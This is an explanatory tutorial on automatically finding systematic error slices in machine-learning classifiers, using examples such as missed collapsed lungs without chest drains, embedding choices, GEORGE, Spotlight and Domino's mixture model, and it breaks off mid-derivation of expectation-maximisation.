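# Finding systematic failure modes in machine learning models automatically: mixture models and latent directions

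## Systematic errors and why they are hard to find

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung" for a chest X-ray. Engineers train it on examples that come with the right answer, called the label, and then test it on held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training. They usually summarise the results by accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the classifier gets right. Accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are scattered across the data or concentrated in one recognisable kind of input. Slice discovery is the search for groups of inputs where errors concentrate, when nobody has marked those groups in advance.

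Much of the research starts from a case in chest radiology. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a neural network that detects fourteen conditions in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. One of the conditions is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then split the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible and measured the network's AUC on each group. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain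 and 0.77 for cases without one.

Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated collapse can kill. The network therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The overall figure mostly reflected its performance on treated patients, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where a label covers several distinct, unrecorded subsets and performance differs between them. The cause here appears to be a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not what the task is about.

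The AUC gap alone does not prove that the model relies on chest drains, because untreated collapses are often small and radiologists miss them too. Olesen, Weng and colleagues provide better evidence in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024). They trained their own networks on two public datasets and found higher scores for collapsed lung whenever a drain was present, even in patients whose lungs had not collapsed. The 80% figure is less secure, because just under half of the collapsed lungs had drains in the annotations that Olesen and colleagues used for the same X-ray collection.

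The counts below are invented, but they show how accuracy can conceal a failure of this kind.

| Group | X-rays | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| No collapse, drain | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| No collapse, no drain | 880 | 866 | 98.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |

A hospital that saw only the bottom row would have little reason to worry. If the classifier missed all twenty untreated patients instead of twelve, accuracy would drop only to 95.2%.

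Not every pneumothorax detector fails this way. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, a study on Harrison.ai's website, reports an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and no meaningful loss in any subgroup tested. But such a test covers only subgroups that the investigators could define. The wider problem has also persisted since 2020. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) documents collapses in performance on particular diagnoses in recent models that process images and text together.

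### The slice discovery problem

A slice is a group of examples that share an attribute, such as X-rays without a chest drain. An error slice is one on which the model does markedly worse than on the rest of the data. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, turned the search for error slices into a formal problem. They write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for its label and $h_\theta$ for the trained classifier. They assume that the data contain $k$ slices, possibly overlapping, and set $S^{(j)}=1$ when an example belongs to slice $j$. With a performance measure $\ell$, such as accuracy, the classifier underperforms on slice $j$ if

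$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h_\theta(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=1] \;<\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(h_\theta(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=0]-\epsilon .$$

In words, average performance is lower inside the slice than outside it by more than a margin $\epsilon$. The margin depends on the application; in their experiments it was ten percentage points of accuracy. The untreated patients in the table easily meet this condition, with 40% accuracy inside the slice and 97.1% on the other 980 X-rays.

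A slice discovery method receives the trained classifier and a set of labelled examples. It does not receive the values of $S^{(j)}$. It returns a number of slicing functions $\psi^{(v)}$, each of which takes an input with its label and answers 1 (in the group) or 0 (outside it). The method succeeds if every true slice $u$ has some slicing function $v$ for which

$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big) > \beta .$$

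The left-hand side is the precision of the returned group, the share of its members that belong to the slice. Suppose a method returns ten X-rays, nine of them from untreated patients. The group's precision is 0.9, which meets a threshold $\beta$ of 0.8 even though it is missing eleven of the twenty untreated patients. This standard is sensible if a person will examine the group to work out what its members have in common, because a few clean examples are enough for that, but it is too weak for finding every affected patient. The criterion also doesn't penalise a method for returning extra groups that match no real slice, which somebody then has to weed out.

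The definition also assumes that each true slice captures a concept a domain expert would recognise. Eyuboglu and colleagues call this coherence, and it is the harder requirement to automate. An algorithm can count errors but cannot directly measure whether a radiologist would find a group meaningful, so every method uses a computable property as a substitute.

### Where error slices come from

From a survey of published failures, Eyuboglu and colleagues distinguish three common origins.

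Some slices are rare. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its average penalty for errors, and a group that makes up 1% of the data barely affects that average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in twenty broad categories with five subcategories each. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. They found a similar pattern in a hip-fracture detector with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the cases.

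Other slices come from correlations. If the label $Y$ is correlated with another attribute $C$ in the training data, the classifier may use $C$ as a substitute and then tend to fail on the slice where $C \neq Y$. In the invented table, this slice is the two middle rows, collapsed lungs without a drain and drains without a collapsed lung. It contains 4% of the X-rays but 22 of the 40 errors, including both missed diagnoses and false alarms. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by training a necktie detector on celebrity photographs selected so that neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8. The detector correctly rejected 99.1% of all people without neckties, but only about half of those who wore glasses.

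Wrong labels are the remaining cause. Annotators may lack expertise on one kind of image, or a labelling rule may fail on pictures from one type of scanner, and the classifier learns the mistakes. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues gave random wrong labels to a quarter of the mountain pictures in CIFAR-100, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%. These slices are hard to audit because the held-out labels often come from the same labelling process, so in some of the apparent errors the classifier is right and the label is wrong.

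Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also list a fourth cause, subtle visual features. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, implanted metal was rarer and less accurately labelled than fractures, yet the classifier detected it almost perfectly (AUC 0.98, against 0.91 for abnormalities in general). Metal is bright and sharply outlined on an X-ray. Rarity and bad labels alone therefore do not determine where a model will fail.

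### Why earlier tools miss them

The most direct approach is to search the recorded attributes of the data. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a system that defines a slice as a combination of conditions on table columns, such as "country = Germany and sex = male". In the paper's example, a model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss, a penalty that is larger for confident mistakes, was 0.35 over 30,000 people but 0.56 for the 400 who held doctorates. Slice Finder compares each slice with the rest of the data and keeps it only if the difference in loss is statistically significant and large enough relative to the spread of the losses. It also has to correct for chance findings, because a search may run thousands of tests, and even eight independent tests at the usual 5% level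 have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of columns, and Slice Finder relies on shortcuts that can overlook a bad slice. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, made an exact search practical. Adding a condition can only shrink a slice and its total error, so their algorithm can discard many combinations without examining them. It ranks the slices by the score

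$$\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right),$$

where $\bar e_S$ is the average error in the slice, $\bar e$ the average error overall, $n$ the number of examples and $|S|$ the size of the slice. The weight $\alpha$ trades severity against size, and SliceLine reports only slices with a positive score. This matters for rare groups. A slice with 2% of the data and fifteen times the average error, the proportions of the untreated patients in the table, scores −17.5 at $\alpha=0.5$ and drops out. At $\alpha=0.9$ it scores 7.7.

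Both systems need columns to search, but an image is a grid of pixels, and few X-ray collections record whether a drain is visible. Even a drain column would not be enough by itself. In the invented table, accuracy on the 900 patients without drains is 97.1%, above the average, because most of them are healthy. The failure appears only when the analyst combines the missing drain with the diagnosis.

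Recorded attributes can also reveal a performance gap without explaining it. Earlier audits had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women. Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery to trace much of that gap to chest drains, which were more common in one sex than the other. Once they balanced the test data for drains, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Slicing by recorded attributes is still the standard approach in medical imaging, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026).

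Saliency maps work on images by highlighting the regions that most influenced a prediction. A bright patch over a chest drain would be a strong hint that the classifier relies on the drain. But each map covers only one image, and Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* that a person would have to examine many maps by hand to learn anything about the whole dataset. Eyuboglu and colleagues add that such inspection is slow and open to confirmation bias. The patients whom the classifier misses also have no drain for a map to highlight.

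Eyuboglu and colleagues tested a widely used image classifier as a car detector on 50,000 photographs and laid out all 155 of its mistakes. Any trend in them is hard to see by eye, and several are cars that the dataset had labelled as something else. Their method later picked out, among other groups, photographs taken from inside a car. Sorting examples by the classifier's confidence does not solve the problem, since a model can have low confidence on many images for unrelated reasons. Jain and colleagues saw this in X-rays of patients without effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. The images their method flagged were blurrier and darker than the rest, and many came from a different exam position. The images with the lowest confidence did not show that trend.

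### Searching without group labels

An automatic method must judge which images are alike without knowing in advance which similarities matter. It does this using an embedding, a vector of numbers that a neural network computes for each input, so that similar inputs tend to lie close together. In an early attempt, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the chest X-ray network's own embeddings of the collapsed lungs. They grouped these with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters, and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so the algorithm had roughly recovered the split that the radiologist found by eye. The same procedure separated almost nothing on the bone and joint X-rays.

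Two methods from 2022 can find systematic errors using CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs that places images and text in one embedding space, where they can be compared. Eyuboglu and colleagues fit a mixture model, which describes data as a blend of overlapping clusters, to the embeddings, labels and classifier's predictions together. The members of a cluster tend to look alike and share one type of error, so each cluster is a candidate failure mode. Jain and colleagues train a simple linear classifier for each class to separate the original model's errors from its correct answers. The boundary between the two defines a single direction in the embedding space, and an example's position along that direction indicates how strongly it fits the class's pattern of failure.

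## Preparing the held-out errors and choosing an embedding

Both methods learn from a classifier's mistakes, but a deep neural network usually fits its training examples nearly perfectly, so it makes almost no mistakes on them. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that the few remaining mistakes reveal little about the network's performance on new inputs.

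Memorisation also makes the training results misleading. Jain and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, as "old" or "young". They chose training data in which old men outnumbered old women four to one, and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. The network had almost no training error, so it classified nearly all the old women in the training set correctly. On new photographs, it classified only 54% of old women correctly, compared with 90% of old men. It had probably memorised individual faces instead of learning what old women have in common.

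Engineers therefore need three sets of labelled data. They fit the classifier to a training set and the slice discovery method to a validation set, then check the discovered groups on a separate test set. This check guards against coincidence, because a group whose errors share a feature only by chance will probably have normal accuracy on fresh data.

### How many errors a method needs

An accurate classifier makes few errors, which leaves few examples for finding failure modes. The CIFAR-10 benchmark, for example, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Setting aside a fifth of them for validation gives 1,000 images per class, and a classifier with 93% accuracy would get about 70 of those wrong. A failure mode that accounted for a third of those errors would have only about 23 examples. The CLIP embedding that Jain and colleagues used has 512 coordinates, so a method could easily find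 a coincidental pattern in so few errors.

For this reason they did most of their CIFAR-10 experiments on a weaker classifier, trained on a fifth of the data. Its accuracy was 79.1%, or about 209 errors per thousand images. A weak model may fail differently from a strong one, but they found similar failure modes when they repeated the analysis with the full training set. More accurate classifiers require more validation images to collect the same number of errors. At 99% accuracy, 70 errors per class would take 7,000 validation images per class.

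The mix of examples matters as much as their number. Jain and colleagues first used a balanced CelebA validation set, with 1,795 faces in each combination of age and gender, and then a skewed set with the same imbalance as the training data. The table gives estimates of the number of "old" class errors in each set, assuming the error rates the team measured on test images (45.8% for old women and 9.6% for old men).

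| Validation set | Old women | Old men | Errors on women | Errors on men | Women's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1,795 | 1,795 | 822 | 172 | 83% |
| Skewed | 810 | 3,240 | 371 | 311 | 54% |

The skewed set loses more than half of the errors on old women, and the rest are mixed with almost as many errors on men. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task harder, but their method still identified gender as the main pattern and picked out the difficult groups better than the classifier's confidence did. The result on the skewed set is more useful in practice because building the balanced set required gender labels, which slice discovery is supposed to do without. The method also recovered the gender pattern from the original CelebA data, where women made up 39.5% of the old faces and 55.0% of the errors on them.

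A method cannot discover a group that is missing from the validation set, and it may not discover one that has only a handful of examples. The invented hospital data in the previous section contained 12 missed diagnoses among untreated patients per 1,000 X-rays, so collecting 100 such errors would take more than 8,000 X-rays. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) tested an extended version of Domino on sets of 300 chest X-rays, of which 60 belonged to a group with many wrong training labels. With one of the embeddings, more than half of the runs produced no valid group. Raising the group's share from 20% to 30% improved the results for every embedding.

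The validation set also needs class labels, since without them nobody can tell which predictions are wrong. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) relaxed this requirement slightly by leaving the labels out of Domino's clustering step, so a hospital could assign new, unlabelled X-rays to existing groups. Measuring each group's accuracy still required labels.

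### Comparing embeddings

The most readily available embedding is the classifier's own activations, the numbers that its last hidden layer computes for each image. Another option is to use a network trained on different data, such as BiT or Inception, which learned to label ordinary photographs. CLIP learned from captions, with training that moves each image towards its own caption and away from the captions of other images. Images that people would describe in similar words therefore tend to lie close together, which should help with coherence. Researchers have trained medical equivalents on X-rays and radiologists' reports.

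Eyuboglu and colleagues compared these options by keeping Domino's clustering algorithm fixed and changing the embedding. They used datasets with a known error slice and scored each result by precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked members that belong to the known slice. Some of the classifiers were real, and others were simulated to answer correctly at chosen rates (for natural images, 40% inside the slice and 75% outside it), with the errors otherwise random.

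With simulated classifiers on natural images, CLIP reached a mean precision-at-10 of 0.570, which was 9 percentage points better than BiT and 23 points better than a network with random weights. With real classifiers, CLIP had no advantage over BiT, but both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points. The real classifiers are closer to practice, but their scores are harder to interpret because these models may have other failures that nobody labelled.

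The gap between CLIP and the classifier's own activations was much smaller for slices caused by a spurious correlation. A plausible explanation from Eyuboglu and colleagues is that a classifier relying on chest drains has to represent them somewhere in its activations. It has no such reason to represent what distinguishes a rare subgroup it never learned to recognise.

Results on chest X-rays were similar. With simulated classifiers, an embedding called ConVIRT, trained on X-rays and their reports, scored 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. With real classifiers, the classifier's own activations scored lowest on rare and mislabelled slices but were competitive on correlation slices. On electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, an embedding trained on 6,254 recordings and their neurologists' reports scored 0.697, compared with 0.532 for the activations of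 a seizure classifier. The EEG comparison used only 30 test cases, and the 95% confidence intervals just overlap.

Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison on the CelebA faces with their own method. Inception features were only slightly worse than CLIP. The original network's activations were much less useful, and they ranked images much as the network's confidence scores did. A linear classifier trained on those activations also predicted that the network was correct on every training image, including those from the difficult groups, so it could not identify training examples that deserved more weight. Together with Domino's results, this suggests that most of the benefit comes from using a broadly trained embedding that is independent of the classifier, not from language. Text is still useful later for describing a group in words.

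There is also a good argument for using the classifier's own activations, which contain only information that its final layer can use. An outside embedding may group images by features that have no effect on the prediction. Olesen and colleagues chose the activations for this reason, and their method recovered the chest-drain shortcut and suggested a new one in a classifier for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Among patients without the condition, ECG cables appeared in 95% of the inspected X-rays from the group on which the classifier performed worst, compared with 10% from the group on which it performed best. Both shortcuts are correlation failures, and the classifier's activations were also competitive on this type of failure in Domino's comparison.

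*LADDER* (2024) combines the two approaches by mapping the classifier's activations into an image-text space. It reports precision-at-10 about 50% higher than earlier methods on medical images, but it also changes how the groups are formed, so the embedding alone may not explain the gain. An auditor who does not know the cause of a failure has good reason to try both the classifier's activations and an independent embedding.

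### Preparing the vectors

Raw embeddings usually need some processing. The coordinates can have very different ranges, and the widest ones dominate any measure of distance. Jain and colleagues first whiten the CLIP vectors, by which they mean subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. (Whitening in the strict sense also removes correlations between coordinates.) They then normalise each vector, scaling it to length 1. For an embedding $z$ with coordinates $z_j$, the two steps are

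$$\tilde z_j=\frac{z_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},\qquad \hat z=\frac{\tilde z}{\lVert\tilde z\rVert_2},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ come from the training images.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, with means of 5 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.05. An image at (6, 0.2) is ordinary on the first coordinate and unusual on the second, but the first value is much larger. Whitening turns the vector into (0.5, 2), and normalising gives roughly (0.24, 0.97), so the unusual coordinate is now the larger one. Normalisation keeps only a vector's direction, which suits a method that represents failures as directions.

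Eyuboglu and colleagues shorten the vectors instead. When an embedding has more than about 256 coordinates, Domino uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and keeps the first 128. This speeds up the fitting considerably and leaves fewer quantities to estimate from limited data, since each cluster needs a mean and a variance for every coordinate.

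However, PCA keeps the directions with the most variance and does not take the errors into account. If an attribute shifts an embedding by a distance $\delta$ and appears in a fraction $p$ of the images, it contributes $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the variance. An attribute in half of the images contributes $0.25\,\delta^2$, about thirteen times as much as an attribute with the same $\delta$ in 2% of them. PCA is therefore most likely to drop rare attributes, even though rarity is one of the main causes of error slices.

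Olesen and colleagues avoid this by making the reduction supervised. They insert a layer with 128 outputs just before the classifier's final layer and train only the new layer on the original task, so that it preserves information relevant to the predictions. Reducing to ten dimensions gave comparable results. Yu and colleagues object to PCA because it mainly preserves straight-line distances, whereas images may lie on a curved surface within the embedding space. They instead link each image to its ten nearest neighbours and search for groups with high loss and many internal links.

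### What an embedding leaves out

No method can find a pattern that is absent from its inputs. A slicing function in either approach depends on the image $x$ only through its embedding $g(x)$, together with the label $y$ and the prediction $\hat y$. Suppose that, among images with the same label and prediction, the embedding carries no information about membership of a slice $S$. Then for any slicing function $\psi$,

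$$P(S=1\mid \psi=1,\,y,\,\hat y)=P(S=1\mid y,\,\hat y).$$

When the embedding has no trace of the feature behind the errors, the method does no better than picking at random from images with that label and prediction. In the invented hospital data, 12 of the 16 missed collapsed lungs had no drain, so an embedding with no trace of drains would still achieve an average precision of 75%. An embedding is useful only to the extent that it beats this figure.

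Liu and colleagues demonstrate this directly. They encoded X-ray images, radiology reports and scan metadata with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on fifteen million scientific image-text pairs, and planted three kinds of failure in small classifiers. The last row of the table shows the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute. The other rows show mean precision-at-10 for the best of up to five groups, so they somewhat overstate performance.

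| Embedding | Spurious correlation | Rare slice | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| All errors, no grouping | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

The rare slice consisted of X-rays taken from the side. The metadata record the viewing angle explicitly, and grouping by the metadata embedding isolated this slice better than grouping by images. In the wrong-label experiment, grouping by images was no better than looking at all the errors together.

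*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP and BiomedCLIP exposed similar performance gaps in a classifier for enlarged hearts. This is more favourable to general-purpose CLIP than the earlier warning by Eyuboglu and colleagues that it would probably represent X-rays poorly. The larger 2026 study, which used the same collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, also found similar gaps with the two embeddings. Group accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 with CLIP and 0.61 to 0.94 with BiomedCLIP. Both embeddings also produced a low-accuracy group in which pacemakers were common.

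However, similar gaps do not show that the embeddings are equally good. With either embedding, the worst group consisted mostly of images that the classifier had called positive, and Bissoto and colleagues found no other concept shared by the images in CLIP's worst group. Since the clustering also used the classifier's predictions, it could have formed such a group with little help from the embedding. The remaining groups differed more. Four of the fifteen BiomedCLIP groups were linked to lung disease, compared with none of the CLIP groups, and only CLIP produced a group associated with high body mass index.

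Newer vision models such as DINOv2, which learned from images alone, may capture details that captions omit. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared DINOv2 with CLIP at recognising images from outside a known set of classes. In one test with closely related categories, the DINOv2 detector had a false-alarm rate of 17.2%, against 29.9% for CLIP, when both were set to accept 95% of the genuine examples. This is a related task, so the result is only indirect evidence about slice discovery. A newer embedding is also not always necessary. Yu and colleagues applied their method to a classifier of hair colour. Using embeddings from a conventional network trained on labelled photographs, the method found a group of blond people on whom the classifier was 32.8% accurate. Using CLIP's standard version, it found a group with 33.8%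 accuracy. The classifier's accuracy on all blond people was 76.4%.

An embedding can also do badly on the same inputs as the classifier under test. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examined six medical image-text models and found that performance often varied with patients' ages. If an embedding represents older patients poorly, it may fail to separate them as a group even when the classifier also does badly on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues raised the same concern about social biases in image-text pairs from the web.

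Some failures depend on a small part of an image, which an embedding of the whole image may barely reflect. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for examining object detectors, combines an embedding of each detected object with one of its surroundings. In one example, the surroundings showed that some misidentified barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar. *GH-ESD* (2025) tests explicit hypotheses about objects and their spatial relations. Other methods replace the visual embedding. Some use influence embeddings, which describe an input by the training examples that affected its prediction. Others use a model's predictions of named concepts, as in *CB-SLICE* (2026).

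## Fitting a mixture model to embeddings, labels and predictions

Once every held-out example has an embedding, the next step is to group the examples in a way that reveals where the classifier fails. Ordinary clustering uses only the embeddings, so it groups similar inputs whether or not the classifier gets them right, and every cluster may contain much the same mix of successes and mistakes. Domino also uses the labels and predictions to form the clusters. Two earlier methods, GEORGE and Spotlight, show why this is useful.

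### GEORGE: clustering within each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which looks for unlabelled subclasses by clustering the classifier's activations within each class. Each cluster is a guess at a subclass, and a second round of training is meant to improve performance on the worst cluster.

The classifier's prediction depends only on the activations, so if two subclasses had identical distributions of activations, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A large accuracy gap therefore implies that the two distributions differ. A clustering algorithm may still miss this difference, because the class may also vary in other, more prominent ways.

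GEORGE first compresses the activations, either with UMAP, which maps points to a few dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, or into a single number that measures where an example lies relative to the classifier's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues call this number the loss component. GEORGE then tries between two and ten clusters per class and keeps the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which is high when points are close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other one.

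Standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. This is a serious flaw because rare subclasses often have low accuracy. When it uses UMAP, GEORGE therefore splits each cluster into five pieces and keeps a piece as a new cluster if it is large enough and its silhouette score improves.

The table shows the precision and recall of the best-matching cluster for some known subclasses. Recall is the share of the subclass that the cluster contains. The digit result comes from a dataset with 95% of the 8s removed, and GEORGE reached it in 80% of runs.

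| Hidden subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Handwritten 8s among digits 5 to 9 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Men among blond people | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Men among blond people, BiT embedding | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

With the classifier's own activations, one cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but only 14% of its members were blond men, so a person who looked at ten random members would see only one or two. The BiT embedding solved this problem, but GEORGE's automatic selection would have rejected it because it had a lower silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the clusters separate.

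GEORGE also found a subclass that nobody had labelled in advance. A skin-lesion classifier had an AUC of 0.957 overall, but nearly half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch that made them easy to recognise. In 70% of runs, GEORGE separated a group of benign lesions without patches, most of which had required a biopsy for diagnosis. The classifier's AUC on benign lesions that required a biopsy was only 0.875.

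GEORGE cannot find a failure that spans classes, such as poor performance on badly lit photographs of both men and women. With UMAP, its clustering also makes no use of the model's errors. The loss component does reflect errors, but it contains almost no other information about the image. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering on it is close to picking out the misclassified examples.

### Spotlight: searching for a region with high loss

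d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, dropped the division into classes and searched directly for a region of the embedding space where the average loss is high. Their method, Spotlight, gives each example a weight that depends on its distance from a movable centre $\mu$:

$$k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0\big).$$

Here $z_i$ is the example's embedding and $\tau$ controls the width of the region. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. With $\tau=0.25$, for instance, an example at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75, and anything beyond distance 2 has none. Spotlight chooses $\mu$ and $\tau$ to maximise the weighted average loss,

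$$\frac{\sum_i k_i L_i}{\sum_i k_i}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i k_i\ge m,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $m$ is a minimum size. Without this minimum, the region could shrink to the single example with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues set it to 2% of the data for images and 5% for text and film ratings, because smaller regions showed no clear theme and larger ones took in too much. The search starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and narrows it gradually. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and runs again.

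In a test on a classifier that predicts gender from face photographs, the five regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The faces in each of GEORGE's three worst clusters shared a label but little else. In a test on Amazon reviews, one region consisted of reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. Sorting the reviews by loss did not reveal this pattern, because nearly all the reviews with the highest loss had star ratings that contradicted the text.

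d'Eon and colleagues also compared Spotlight with an ordinary Gaussian mixture, which models each cluster with a bell-shaped distribution. On three of four datasets, the first region had a higher average loss than any of the mixture's clusters. On the Amazon reviews, two clusters had a higher loss, but they covered fewer examples. Clustering that ignores the errors can split one large failure across several groups.

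Spotlight cannot distinguish opposite mistakes using only the loss, so it may combine them in one region. For example, the usual loss is about 2.3 both when a classifier is 90% confident that an old face is young and when it is 90% confident that a young face is old.

The minimum size also limits which groups it can isolate. If a slice makes up 0.5% of the data and the region must have a total weight of at least 2%, the slice can supply at most a quarter of the region's weight. $\tau$ is the same in every direction, so the region is always a sphere, even if the failure covers a long, narrow part of the space.

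The results were also less clear on some data, such as chest X-rays. Spotlight picked out X-rays with a letter "R" at the side and X-rays with very high contrast, but both patterns were already easy to see among the highest-loss images. d'Eon and colleagues warn that the method may also struggle when a network has learned a spurious correlation. For example, a network that identifies birds by their backgrounds may barely represent the birds, so Spotlight would have little information to separate them.

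### Domino's model of the data

Adding each example's loss to its embedding as an extra coordinate lets clustering take errors into account. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails to identify error slices, probably because the other coordinates contribute much more to the distances between examples. Suppose an embedding has 128 coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two random examples is then 256 on average. If their losses differ by 2, the extra coordinate adds only 4, so the clustering barely changes.

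Sohoni and colleagues similarly got worse results when they appended the loss component to the UMAP coordinates. One remedy is to reduce the embedding's dimension first. For example, PlaneSpot, a method from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), adds a weighted confidence score to a two-dimensional embedding. Giving the loss more weight would also help, but the loss would still not show which kind of error occurred.

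Domino instead treats the true label and the prediction as two separate variables. Its error-aware mixture model assumes that the data come from several components, each a candidate slice. Every example belongs to one component, which determines separate probability distributions for the embedding, the label and the prediction. For example, a component of old faces that the classifier mistakes for young ones would usually have the label "old" and the prediction "young", and this mismatch identifies it as a group of errors.

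Fitting the model means choosing its parameters to maximise

$$J(\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{\bar k}\pi_j\;\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\;\hat p_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}.$$

The sum over $i$ covers the $n$ validation examples, each with an embedding $z_i$, a label $y_i$ and a prediction $\hat y_i$. The sum over $j$ covers the $\bar k$ components. Component $j$ accounts for a share $\pi_j$ of the data, and its embeddings follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$. The density of this distribution at $z_i$ is $\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$. The component's label frequencies are $p_j$ and its prediction frequencies are $\hat p_j$. The symbol $\phi$ stands for all these parameters.

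The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions matter relative to the embedding. At $\gamma=0$ they have no effect, and the model reduces to ordinary clustering. At $\gamma=1$ the formula is the standard log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the observed data. Larger values make each component purer in its labels and predictions, but may make its examples less visually similar.

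Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that embedding, label and prediction are independent within a component, which is a simplification. In a group of dimly lit faces, for example, errors might be most common in the darkest images, and the model could represent that trend only by splitting the group. The assumption also means that no term in the model directly compares a particular prediction with its label, which causes a problem when Domino ranks its components.

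Unlike Spotlight, Domino covers the whole dataset, has no minimum slice size, and separates false positives from false negatives. It also allows a slice to have a different width in each direction of the embedding space. Other descriptions of the input can replace the embedding. *CB-SLICE*, for example, fits a Gaussian mixture to a model's scores for named concepts.

### Deriving the two fitting steps

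The best parameters depend on which examples belong to each component. Because this membership is unknown, Domino cannot solve for the parameters in one step. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between estimating the membership and updating the parameters.

To see why this works, let $a_{ij}$ be the product inside the inner sum of $J$, so that each example contributes $\log\sum_j a_{ij}$. Let $r_{ij}$ be any positive weights that add up to 1 over the components. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs:

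$$\log\sum_j a_{ij}=\log\sum_j r_{ij}\frac{a_{ij}}{r_{ij}}\;\ge\;\sum_j r_{ij}\log\frac{a_{ij}}{r_{ij}}.$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the example's contribution. The two sides are equal when $a_{ij}/r_{ij}$ is the same for every component, which gives the expectation step:

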